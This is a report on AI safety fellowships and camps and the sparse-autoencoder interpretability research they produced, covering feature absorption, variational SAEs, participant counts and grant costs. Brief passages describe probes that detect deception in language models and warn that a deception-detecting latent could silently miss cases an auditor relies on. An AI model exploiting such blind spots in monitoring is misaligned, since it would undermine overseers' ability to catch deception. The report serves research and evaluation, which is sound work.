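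The same team completed a second project, which tested whether Gemma-2-2B plans ahead when it writes code. The team built a semi-automated procedure for distinguishing planning from improvisation and found that the model often improvises, even on tasks where earlier work had reported planning in other models. So the lack of a firm result on SAE errors doesn't mean that the team was weak or disorganised.

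### Data with known features

A second camp team, Towards Understanding Features, had ten members split between an American and a European group. The Americans mostly worked on individual projects and discussed them once a week. One of them, Jake Ward, asked when SAEs learn the true features of their data. He built a synthetic dataset and set out to devise statistical tests that would also work on real data.

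Synthetic data, as in ARENA's toy exercises, lets a researcher check the SAE's latents against the true directions. The researcher can also vary the number of features, their sparsity or how often they occur together to find out when the SAE fails.

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, and an SAE will always learn some directions, even from random vectors with no features, because it is trained to reduce the loss. A useful test therefore has to measure whether the latents fit the data better than expected if the data had no such structure. AI Safety Camp's summary gives Ward's aims but no results.

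His teammate Jacob Drori used a crosscoder to study how features emerge during training. One way to do this is to save copies of a model at different stages of training and train one crosscoder on all of them. The decoder has a separate direction for each latent in each copy, so a latent that is nearly absent early in training has a very short direction for the early copies and a longer one for later copies.

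### A prior for features that occur together

The SPAR project with the most detailed record is "Hybrid VAE-SAE Architectures Exploration", in which Yuxiao Li mentored six people in spring 2025. The team started from a weakness of the usual sparsity penalty, which applies to each latent separately even though many features of language tend to occur together, such as "this text is in French" and "this word has an accent". Such correlations can lead an SAE to split a feature into several latents or let one latent absorb another.

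The team replaced the penalty with a prior, a probability distribution that describes in advance how latent activations should behave. The encoder of this variational SAE, or V-SAE, produces a mean and a variance for each latent instead of a single activation. The loss then measures how far the encoder's distribution q departs from the prior p:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α KL(q ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The coefficient α plays the same role as λ in an ordinary SAE.

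Suppose that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero for each of two latents, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ between them. If the latents have mean activations m₁ and m₂, the part of the penalty that depends on these means is

(m₁² − 2ρ m₁m₂ + m₂²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

| Mean activations | Penalty with ρ = 0 | Penalty with ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.39 |

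With independent latents, the penalty for activating both is twice the penalty for activating one, but with a correlation of 0.8, it is much smaller than the penalty for activating one alone. A researcher who knows that two features usually occur together can therefore build this into the training.

Because the bell-curve prior penalises squares, it encourages the V-SAE to spread a feature over several latents, which is the opposite of sparsity. With ρ = 0, the penalty is 0.50 for one latent at 1 but only 0.25 in total for two latents at 1/2. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases.

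In June 2025, the team published a comparison of a standard SAE and a V-SAE on synthetic data. For each test, the team generated 10,000 vectors from known directions and trained a V-SAE and a standard SAE with an L1 penalty. Both had 32 latents.

| Features in the data | Error, standard SAE | Error, V-SAE | Active latents, standard SAE | Active latents, V-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 0.015 | 0.010 | 8 | 12 |
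| Two at 45 degrees | 0.020 | 0.014 | 8 | 12 |
| Three that occur together | 0.025 | 0.018 | 10 | 14 |
| Three that tend to exclude each other | 0.030 | 0.022 | 10 | 13 |
| Both kinds of group | 0.028 | 0.020 | 11 | 14 |
| Random pattern of correlations | 0.032 | 0.025 | 12 | 15 |

The V-SAE's error was 22% to 33% lower in every test, but it also had more latents active, which usually improves reconstruction. The team counted the lower error as a success and described the V-SAE's sparsity as comparable or higher, although having more active latents made it less sparse. To separate the effect of the prior from that of the extra latents, the team would have had to adjust the two penalties until L0 was equal.

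The standard SAE was also a weak baseline. The data had only two features, so an SAE that had learned them would need at most two active latents per input. This one used eight, probably because its sparsity penalty was too low. The data also suited the V-SAE better, because the team drew feature strengths from a bell curve. That matches the V-SAE's prior, but it also makes nearly every feature present on every input, whereas SAEs are based on the assumption that most features are usually absent.

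The team also claimed that a prior with a correlation of 0.8 recovers features far more cleanly than an independent prior. In its tables, the team reported error and sparsity but not how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, even though this would have been easy to compute on synthetic data.

After the round ended in May, the team looked for groups of related features in a real model's embeddings. These groups appear as blocks in a plot of the similarity between every pair of features. In July, *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs* (Li, Panteleev and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to crosscoders and to Ladder SAEs, which were meant to capture hierarchical structure. In August, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2025) again compared variational and standard SAEs. Li returned as a mentor in spring 2026 with a project that again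 combined SAEs, toy models and structured priors.

### Agents that explain latents

In another SPAR project, Georg Lange's team worked on the task of labelling latents by building AI agents that use SAEs and cross-layer transcoders to explain a model's internal features. A cross-layer transcoder is like the transcoders in ARENA's exercises, except that each latent can contribute to the output of several later MLP layers, which shortens the chains of connections researchers have to follow.

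Cunningham et al. and Goodfire had already used language models to label latents. Unlike a model given a fixed set of examples, an agent can test its label by writing a sentence that should activate the latent and running it, then revise the label if the latent doesn't activate. ARENA learners do the same by hand on Neuronpedia.

In the spring 2026 follow-up project, Lange proposed having agents read whole attribution graphs, which he noted can have thousands of nodes, find the important parts and describe what they do. A wrong description of a circuit is harder to notice than a wrong label for one latent, because it can fit every node and still misstate how the nodes work together. Lange's plan also includes targeted experiments, which would give readers some way to catch such mistakes.

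SPAR's other SAE project in spring 2025 had three mentees and the most prominent SAE researchers as mentors, Tom McGrath and Liv Gorton. Its title, "Understanding Neural Networks with Sparse Autoencoders", is too general to show what the team studied.

### Mentor time, dropout and unfinished work

A SPAR mentor who commits two hours a week gives a project about 26 hours in total, or a little over four hours per mentee in a team with six mentees, like Li's. At ten hours a week, each mentee would get almost 22 hours. A mentee on a badly supervised project could therefore spend weeks on an error that an experienced researcher would spot in a few minutes, such as comparing two SAEs that differ in L0.

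Dropout is harder to measure. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and listed 43 at its Demo Day, but the other three may have merged with another project or chosen not to present. Five of Li's six mentees co-authored the June post, and four co-authored the July and August posts. This is good persistence for unpaid work after a program ends, though people can contribute without being listed as authors or leave for a job.

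Unlike the camp, SPAR has let people join several projects at once. The Demo Day list has about 177 mentee places, nine of them on SAE projects, and one person holds three places. Some people also joined both programs. Connor Watts appears on the camp's SAE errors team and on McGrath and Gorton's SPAR project, and the two projects overlapped by more than two months. Adding the two programs' participant totals together would count such people twice.

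The camp has tried to reduce dropout by paying stipends. In its funding request, it calls stipends of $1,500 for leads and $1,000 for team members a "commitment device" that also spares young researchers from taking other work. It pays leads first, then members in low-income countries, and the rest only if enough money remains.

Unfinished projects were common at the 2025 camp, and not only among those on SAEs. A team of 23 studied how transformers process numerical series, reported intermediate results and planned to continue. Another team built a crosscoder to look for latents shared by GPT-2 and recordings of human brain activity, but the team reported only small correlations, which it found with a different method. The camp publishes such results alongside its successes, so later teams can learn where others got stuck.

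A four-person team in the same edition used linear probes to detect deception in language models and submitted a workshop paper after about a month and a half. The probes did about as well as a language model acting as judge, in line with a paper Apollo Research produced at the same time. It helped that a probe is quick to train once the labelled data exist, and that the team had an obvious baseline from the start. The SAE errors team, by contrast, had to train a new kind of SAE before it could test its main hypothesis.

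### Arb Research's assessment of the camp

Arb tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. Sam Holton, who led the study, examined the fourth to sixth editions. All three took place online and long enough ago that participants had had time to publish.

Holton searched for the publications of 101 participants. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, not counting their camp project and anything that grew from it. He then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight, or 7.9%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

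Arb also sent out a survey and got 24 responses. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong opinions are more likely to respond, so four in 24 is probably too high. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't respond, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6%. Holton estimated the rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

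The study has no comparison group, so some of the eight might have become researchers without the camp. Publication is also a modest test, and Arb did not try to judge the quality of the research. One reader objected that the editions differed too much in format, leadership and participants to assess together. Holton shared this concern about the early editions, which met in person, so he trusted the figures from the online editions more.

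Arb also had ties to the camp, which it disclosed. Its two directors had taken part in earlier editions, and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication. Holton worked independently, but one of the organisers agreed in a later discussion that readers had reason to be somewhat sceptical of the findings.

These results don't measure SAE work, because the editions Holton studied took place before SAEs became widely known. The five alumni papers Arb names as important are about policymaking, reinforcement learning and human values. At most, the study suggests that a part-time project can bring a small share of newcomers into research.

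In a reply, MATS objected to comparing programs by how many researchers they convert. MATS mainly tries to speed up people already heading for safety research, and many of the applicants it rejects are proficient researchers or engineers. The camp's organiser agreed that the programs serve different purposes. Some of the camp's participants are academics and software engineers who want to try safety research without leaving their jobs, which a full-time fellowship doesn't allow.

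## What full-time fellows produced at LASR Labs and MATS

LASR Labs and MATS pay people to leave their jobs or studies for about three months and do research full time. A LASR team of four working 40 hours a week puts in about 2,000 hours over 13 weeks, while an AI Safety Camp team of the same size working the minimum of 10 hours a week puts in about 520. In 2024, one LASR team found a basic flaw in SAEs, which it named feature absorption.

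### Terms and selection

The terms below apply to all fellows, whatever their subject, in the rounds that start in January 2027. They come from LASR Labs' call for applicants and the MATS *Frequently asked questions*.

| | LASR Labs | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Place | London | Berkeley or London |
| Stipend | £15,000 | $19,200 |
| Other support | Food, office space, flights | Housing, travel, weekday meals, office space, $24,000 of compute |
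| Work | Teams of three or four write a paper | Each fellow has a project, sometimes with others |
| Guidance | An experienced supervisor and LASR staff | A mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually a research manager |
| Selection | Skills assessment and interview | Reasoning test, further assessments, mentor's review |

LASR fellows spend their first week (week 0) studying and criticising possible projects. They then rank the projects, and LASR sorts the fellows into teams. This gives them some practice at choosing a question, which they can't get from ARENA's exercises. They spend the other 12 weeks on a paper, which they have to submit somewhere, if only as a preprint.

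Robertson (2024), in *LASR Labs: Apply by Oct 27th*, advertised a stipend of £11,000, and Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, announced the same amount for that summer's round. According to an unofficial copy of a later call from LASR Labs, the summer 2024 cohort produced five papers, all accepted at NeurIPS workshops. That number suggests a small cohort of 15 to 20 fellows. At least one of the papers was about SAEs.

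MATS is much larger. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report 63 fellows and 20 mentors that winter. MATS accepted 77 fellows for the following winter, and in *Summer 2026* it announced its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour on the advice of alumni, according to Rocket and colleagues, but the 2027 stipend works out at $40 an hour again.

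Applicants to MATS first fill out a form and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research who advance then take one or two assessments of their coding and research taste, and the coding assessment lasts three to five hours, according to MATS. Mentors then review the applicants to their projects, often with interviews and more tests. Neither program requires previous work on AI safety, but LASR expects successful applicants to have some relevant background, such as a doctorate in a technical field or machine learning work in industry. Its past fellows include engineers with ten years at Google.

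Neither program reports how many fellows work on SAEs. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the presentations at MATS featured interpretability, a much broader category. Interpretability was still one of five tracks in the winter 2024–25 program. The seven tracks for 2027 don't include it by name, so most interpretability projects presumably fall under "Empirical". Neel Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, now tells applicants that he will use whatever method suits the problem, including simply reading a model's written reasoning.

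### Finding words that start with S

Four LASR fellows, David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar, studied how reliably a latent tracks the property it seems to represent, with Joseph Bloom as their supervisor. They chose the first letter of a word as the property because the correct answer is known for every input.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the residual stream at the token "dog", before the model had answered. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% to test the probes and the latents.

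The team took the latents from Gemma Scope. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest. The team then treated each chosen latent as a classifier that gives a positive result whenever the latent is active.

A classifier can fail in two ways, and the team measured both. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

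F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 would score 0.81. The score is low if either number is low, so a latent with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the words scores 0.18.

No SAE did as well as the probes. SAE latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and low precision and high recall when it was high. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The team warned against treating these as ideal settings, because the best L0 also differed from letter to letter.

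The probes had an advantage over the SAEs because the team trained only the probes on labels. But the probes' success shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form. If a latent for "starts with S" misses a word that the probe gets right, something must have gone wrong in the SAE, since the model did represent the letter. Bloom made this point in an online discussion, where he said the work was about how SAEs obscure what a model does.

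### The missing word "short"

Latent 6510 in one layer 3 SAE looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on many S words but not on "short", even though Gemma could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

Another latent, number 1085, fired on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT". Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main latent would have.

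To check whether the model used this, the team set latents to zero one at a time and measured the effect on the correct letter's score minus the average score of the other 25. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6 points, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After the team removed only the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the probe, zeroing the latent had no significant effect. The model therefore got the first letter from the small component along the probe, not from the rest of what the latent represents about "short".

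A person who looked up latent 6510 on Neuronpedia would see words starting with S among its top texts and have no reason to suspect that it fails to fire on others. Top texts show only where a latent fires, and absorption keeps it from firing on some words where it should. Even a careful test on random S words could miss the problem if the sample left out the words the latent doesn't fire on.

Absorption also makes some of the results from the sprints harder to interpret. The medical team at Apart's Goodfire hackathon suggested that an inactive latent might mean the model didn't know a disease. Another possibility is that a latent for that disease was active instead.

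### Why training rewards the gap

The cause is the sparsity penalty combined with a hierarchy of features, in which one feature implies another. For example, "snake" implies "starts with S", but many other words start with S.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and k the direction for "snake". Both have length one, and they are at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, the model's activation vector is s + k for "snake" and s for any other S word.

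An easily interpretable SAE would have one latent for each direction. On "snake", both latents would fire at 1, for a summed activation of 2. But an SAE can instead give its "snake" latent the combined direction (s + k)/√2, which has length one. If this latent fires at √2, or about 1.41, it reconstructs s + k exactly on its own. With a λ of 0.4, the penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.57 and the reconstruction error stays at zero.

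To get this saving, the SAE has to keep its general latent silent on "snake" while letting it fire on other S words. It can do so because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. If the general latent's encoder weights are s − k, then

on another S word: (s − k) · s = 1

on "snake": (s − k) · (s + k) = 1 − 1 = 0

The general latent's decoder direction is still s, so it looks correct on most S words. The "snake" latent can have encoder weights of √2 k, which give √2 on "snake" and 0 on other S words. The autoencoder then reconstructs both kinds of word perfectly. The gain in sparsity adds no error on any input, because "snake" always starts with S.

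One reader of the team's results suggested that an SAE might do this because it has too few latents to learn every feature. Chanin and colleagues ran an experiment that tests the simplest case of this idea, though they may not have designed it to. They used a toy dataset of four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The team then changed one thing, making a feature present on 5% of inputs occur only together with another present on 25%. The SAE still recovered the other two features, but it learned the absorption pattern above for these two, even though it had a latent available for every feature.

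Real features vary in strength. When the general feature's strength varied in the toy data, its latent often fired weakly alongside the specific one, which the team called partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and when the general feature weakened to 0.75, its latent stopped firing. The combined latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so the SAE sometimes uses a little of the general latent to correct the mixture.

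Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67. Absorption therefore doesn't require a strict logical link between two features, as long as they usually occur together.

TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage because they have no L1 penalty, but they still have absorption. If K is 2 and "snake" uses only one latent instead of two, the second place is free for another feature in the text, which improves the reconstruction.

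*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up from October 2024, found that absorption disappeared in the toy model when the encoder and decoder had to share weights. In the example, a latent that reads s − k would then also write s − k, which subtracts "snake" from every other S word and makes the reconstruction worse. It is less clear whether this would help in a real model, where features overlap and separate weights let the encoder filter out interference from neighbouring directions. Bloom thought shared and separate weights were worth comparing on language models.

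### Counting absorption

The team needed to count cases like the "short" example to find out how common they were. It also had to separate absorption from feature splitting, in which a general latent divides into a few specific ones that are still easy to interpret. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one latent fired on words with a capital L and another on words with a small l, so together they covered all L words.

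The team measured the absorption rate for each letter as follows:

1. Train probes that can use only the best one, two, three or more latents. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split.
2. Find the tokens on which all of the letter's latents are silent although the ordinary linear probe gives the right answer. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
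3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each active latent would hurt the model's answer.
4. Count the token as a case of absorption if the most important latent leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words for some letter and the latents miss 150 of them. If 60 of the 150 pass the test in the fourth step, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 90 may be ordinary mistakes, or cases where several latents shared the absorbed feature, which this measure leaves out.

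It also leaves out partial absorption, since the main latents have to be completely inactive. Chanin and colleagues therefore considered the rate an underestimate. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, which gave them some freedom to produce the result they expected, but they reported that a wide range of values would have worked about as well (0.5 to 3.0 for the lead over the next latent).

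The measure works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, attention heads copy the first letter from the word itself to the end of the prompt, where the model will give its answer. Removing a latent at the word's own position after that has little effect, even if the SAE is still absorbing features there. The team described a substitute that doesn't have this limit. It compares how much of the probe's direction one latent contributes with how much the original activation contains:

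share = (contribution of the latent · probe direction) / (original activation · probe direction)

This is also much faster to compute, but it no longer proves that the model uses the absorbed information.

The team tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in every one. The rate varied widely between letters and rose with both the number of latents and sparsity. Both trends fit the mechanism, because a larger SAE has room for more specific latents, such as one for a single word, that can each cause absorption, and using one latent instead of two helps more in a sparser SAE. The large, sparse SAEs that people usually prefer are therefore more prone to absorption. Intermediate settings reduced it but didn't remove it.

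Chanin and colleagues also tried to make Gemma name the wrong letter by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and turning on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, this worked fairly well on average, though its effect ranged from complete for some words to none for others. One would expect this if other latents held the letter for some words, but the team didn't test whether absorption was the reason.

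A reader pointed out that spelling may be an unusual case. The team expected the same problem wherever a common feature occurs with rarer ones, as "noun" does with "dog", but had not tested this. Anyone can check whether "short" begins with S, but the problem will be much harder to find for the properties that safety researchers care about most. For example, nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a model is being deceptive.

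### From a workshop paper to an oral presentation

NeurIPS lists a 2024 workshop version of *A is for Absorption* with the subtitle *Studying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Splitting and Absorption in Spelling Tasks*. In the abstract, the team wrote that absorption "may present an obstacle" to the practical use of SAEs. When the team announced its results that year, it acknowledged that the study was limited to one model, one SAE design and one task.

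The latest version removes two of these limits. The team used SAELens to train standard SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. It found absorption in these too. It trained each SAE on a single A100 graphics card and wrote that it would have tested more designs with more computing power. The only task is still identifying first letters, but the team has dropped the mention of spelling from the subtitle and now says in the abstract that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever features form a hierarchy.

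Much of the evidence for that stronger claim comes from the toy models, and the rest comes from a proof in an appendix. Participants in the winter 2024–25 round of MATS first sketched the proof. They used "elephant" and "animal" as the two features and a number δ for the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). As δ rises, the specific latent takes on more of the general direction and the general latent fires less, while the reconstruction stays perfect.

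In both versions of the proof, the summed activation under an L1 penalty is 2 − δ, so full absorption halves it from 2 to 1. But this lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than one, which SAE training normally forbids. With the length fixed at one, the specific latent has to fire more strongly, and the sum becomes

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

| Degree of absorption δ | General latent | Specific latent | Sum |
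|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The saving is 0.59 rather than 1, but the sum still falls throughout, so the conclusion holds for this family of solutions and for features at right angles. The proof doesn't show that an SAE trained on a real model will always reach full absorption.

The MATS participants explained why this could matter for safety. An SAE might have a latent that seems to detect deception but has learned "deception, except in these cases", and an auditor who relied on it would miss those cases. They considered Matryoshka SAEs a promising remedy. These train the first few latents to reconstruct the whole activation without the rest. If a "starts with S" latent is in that first group and the "snake" latent isn't, the group's reconstruction gets worse when the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "snake",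 so training discourages that failure.

The online bibliography ML Anthology lists the four fellows and Bloom as authors on the workshop paper, and adds Satvik Golechha on the conference paper. Chanin and colleagues presented the result as an oral at NeurIPS on 4 December 2025, more than a year after the fellows had started. LASR Labs says it had three papers at that year's main conference, including one oral.

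### Supervised dictionaries at MATS

The LASR team used linear probes as its standard of comparison. The MATS project that tested SAEs on indirect object identification built its standard from labels instead. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) thank the program, then called SERI MATS, for making the research possible. Georg Lange later led the SPAR project on agents that explain latents.

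In the earlier example, where the model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary, three things matter for the answer: who receives the drink, who gives it, and which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues made a vector for every possible value of each. They averaged GPT-2 Small's activations over all sentences in which Mary receives the drink, and subtracted the average over all sentences:

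u_Mary = average(activation, if Mary receives) − average(activation)

They did the same for the other names and for the order. The overall average plus the three vectors that apply to a sentence approximates that sentence's activation. An SAE also approximates activations by adding vectors, but it learns its latents without labels. The team's set of vectors, which it called a supervised dictionary, therefore shows roughly how well an SAE could do at best.

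In the hardest test, the researchers edited an activation to make the model act as if Alex had received the drink. They subtracted u_Mary and added u_Alex or, with an SAE, removed one latent and added another. They counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a real sentence about Alex.

An SAE could pass this test without separating one property from another if it had a separate latent for every combination of names and order, because replacing one latent would then replace everything about the sentence. The team calculated that this would take about 100,000 latents, far more than its SAEs had. It also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, to detect milder forms of the problem.

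Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs, and to a lesser extent gated SAEs, came close, especially when the researchers could pick whichever latents worked best for each edit. Both did less well when the researchers had to pick latents by how well they matched a name. So a latent can be useful for controlling a model without matching the label a person would give it.

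These good results came from SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind. Standard SAEs trained on general web text, the kind beginners usually load, did even worse at editing than standard SAEs trained on the task. The method also requires researchers to know which properties matter before they start. That was easy for indirect object identification, a well-studied task whose sentences all follow a template, but few tasks that people care about are so well understood.

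MATS had a part in other SAE work too, including the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

### What the fellowships added

Gemma Scope is free and the first-letter task needs no special data, so a team at a weekend sprint could have trained the probes and found that they did better than the latents. The team would probably have had to stop there. Chanin and colleagues went on to investigate why the latents did worse, traced one case in detail, designed a measure and ran it on hundreds of SAEs. Each step depended on the result of the one before, so it would have been hard to split the work among people with only a few hours a week.

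Supervision also mattered. Bloom had helped build both SAELens and Neuronpedia, so he knew the tools and many of the ways they can mislead. At MATS, Nanda supplied the initial idea of making a supervised dictionary and comparing SAEs with it, and Aleksandar Makelov and Lange designed and ran the experiments. An hour a week with a mentor gives a fellow at least 12 hours over 12 weeks, nearly three times each mentee's share in a SPAR team of six with a mentor for two hours a week.

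The fellows did much of the work on the absorption paper after the 13 weeks ended, including the toy experiments and tests of other models and SAE designs. LASR's published terms don't include paid time for this. MATS offers funded extensions of six to 12 months, and in recent rounds it has accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one. MATS reports that 75% of the 36 fellows in a four-month extension in 2024 published something, but this includes blog posts and code as well as papers, and covers all subjects.

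Not everyone who worked on the absorption paper was a beginner. Chanin was also affiliated with University College London, and the paper lists him as a SAELens author, but doesn't specify whether he worked on it before the fellowship. Golechha, who joined later and was not one of the four fellows, had three other workshop papers in 2024, according to ML Anthology. He has since supervised fellows at LASR, as has ARENA's Callum McDougall.

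## How many people each format reached, and at what cost

Comparing the formats requires hours as well as headcounts. The four LASR fellows who found feature absorption had about 1,920 hours for it during the fellowship (12 weeks at 40 hours a week each). Participants at one of Apart's first hackathons worked 17 hours on average, according to *Join the Interpretability Research Hackathon*, so it would take about 113 of them to match that total. In the table, ≈ marks an estimate, and "on record" means that a paper, post or team list connects a person with SAE work.

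| Format | People per round | People in total | On record with SAEs | Hours on SAEs per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA exercises online | No rounds | Unknown | 1 | ≈21 for three sets |
| ARENA course | 11 to 33 | 154 since 2024 | None by name | ≈0 to 21 |
| Apart sprints | ≈110 | Over 6,000 since 2022 | ≈9 | ≈17 |
| AI Safety Camp | ≈130 | ≈400 since 2024 | 17 | At least 130 |
| SPAR | 177 to over 500 | ≈1,200 since 2025 | 9 | 65 to 260 |
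| LASR Labs | ≈15 to 20 | At least 15 | 4 | ≈480 |
| MATS | 63 to 120 | At least 260 | At least 3 | ≈480 |

The ARENA hours are calculated at one seven-hour day per exercise set. The two core sets take two of the interpretability week's five days, which leaves three days for sets the participant picks. Someone who picks only SAE sets gets 21 hours on SAEs, and someone who picks only other sets gets none. Apart's average is based on the totals Apart Research gave in early 2026, which were more than 6,000 participants and 55 events. Its SAE figure is three teams at three people each.

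The camp's total is an estimate based on 80 projects with five people each, the ratio in its 2024 edition. SPAR's total is the sum of 177 places in spring 2025, 200 that fall, roughly 340 in spring 2026, and 500 in the current round. The spring 2026 figure is 137 projects multiplied by the previous round's 2.5 mentees per project. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, expects to accept "well over 500" in the current round. The MATS total covers only three cohorts.

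About 40 people are recorded as having used SAEs, out of some 8,000 places. Many more must have used them, since ARENA has taught the method to six cohorts and doesn't report how many participants chose it.

### Opening, registering, finishing and using

Programs also measure reach at different stages. ARENA 8.0 had 571 applications, 27 people who started and 26 who finished, and any of these could be reported as its reach. The number of people who have ever opened one of its notebooks could also be reported, but it would be the largest and least informative figure, because opening a notebook takes one click.

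Finishing means something different in each format. An ARENA participant finishes by staying until the last day, even if she got through only half of the interpretability week. A sprint participant has to submit a report, and a LASR fellow has to submit a paper. At the Bogotá site of one Apart sprint, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day (76%) submitted a report, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. For all of its sprints up to November 2025, Apart Research counted 485 reports and over 5,000 participants, so with three people per team, at most about 29% submitted anything. The true share is probably higher, since Apart seems not to have updated its count of reports, but even its earlier totals gave only about half. The Bogotá rate may be higher partly because the organiser left out people who signed up and never came, and working in the same room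 as teammates probably helped too.

Nine of the 13 Bogotá participants who answered a survey beforehand had at most taken a course in AI safety or read about it. A sprint can therefore reach beginners, which the more selective programs rarely do.

Hardly anyone has counted the people who went on to use SAEs. The closest count comes from Kairos, which recently searched for former participants in any of its programs who now work full time at core AI safety organisations and found around 80. An AI agent looked people up, and staff checked each match by hand. AI Safety Camp similarly credits its alumni with 43 jobs in the field. Even if complete, both counts would be poor measures of SAE use, because they would include a policy analyst who has never used an SAE and might miss a doctoral student who trains them at a university. Kairos could have its agent search the same names for later papers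 and code that use SAEs with little extra work.

### What the grants paid for

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has funded most of these programs. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of its funding, lists many of the same grants. The table includes only funding that can be matched, sometimes only roughly, to a group of people.

| What the money covers | Amount | People | Per person |
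|---|---|---|---|
| Apart's sprints, 2025 | $161,280 | ≈1,300 | ≈$120 |
| AI Safety Camp, 10th edition | $103,000 | ≈135 | ≈$760 |
| ARENA 3.0 to 8.0 | $1,453,519 | 154 | ≈$9,400 |
| MATS, summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 | $3,382,029 | ≈154 | ≈$22,000 |
| MATS research expenses, winter 2024–25 | $660,000 | 77 | ≈$8,600 |

ARENA's early grants are the easiest to match to specific courses. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a page on a website that compiles grant records by machine, lists a grant of $98,186 in November 2023, two months before the third course, which had 11 participants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) lists a grant of $318,272 in July 2024, two months before the fourth course, which had 33 participants. If each grant paid for the next course, the third cost about $8,900 per participant and the fourth about $9,600.

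Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists a grant of $1,037,061 but doesn't name the courses it was for. If it covered 5.0 and 6.0, it comes to $18,900 per participant. If it covered all four courses from 5.0 to 8.0, it comes to $9,400, which fits the earlier costs. However, ARENA thanks Coefficient Giving in its report on 8.0, possibly for a newer grant, in which case the true cost would be higher. Whatever the total, SAEs account for a small part of it. A participant who chose every SAE set would spend three of the 25 days on them, or about $1,100 of the $9,400.

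Apart Research's grant was for monthly hackathons, according to Longterm Wiki. The table assumes that the grant lasted a year and that each event drew the average 110 people. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, Apart claimed over 200 participants a month, which would lower the cost per participant to $67. Neither figure includes the value of free access to tools from partners such as Goodfire. Apart raised another $619,921 in that campaign, but this shouldn't be divided by sprint participants because Apart spends most of its working hours on its lab and on the program that turns sprint reports into papers.

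For its 10th edition, AI Safety Camp received $65,500 through the donation site Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That is about $760 per person, assuming five people on each of the 27 projects that reported results. The camp also expected to have at least $21,000 left over from past editions, so it may have spent closer to $600 per person.

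Stipends greatly increase that price. AI Safety Camp's minimum budget for the next edition was $61,000 for two organisers and 25 projects, or about $490 per person. With stipends for everyone who wanted one, the camp would have needed $300,000 for 40 projects and just over 150 people, or about $2,000 each. It had raised $45,115 on Manifund when it last showed a total.

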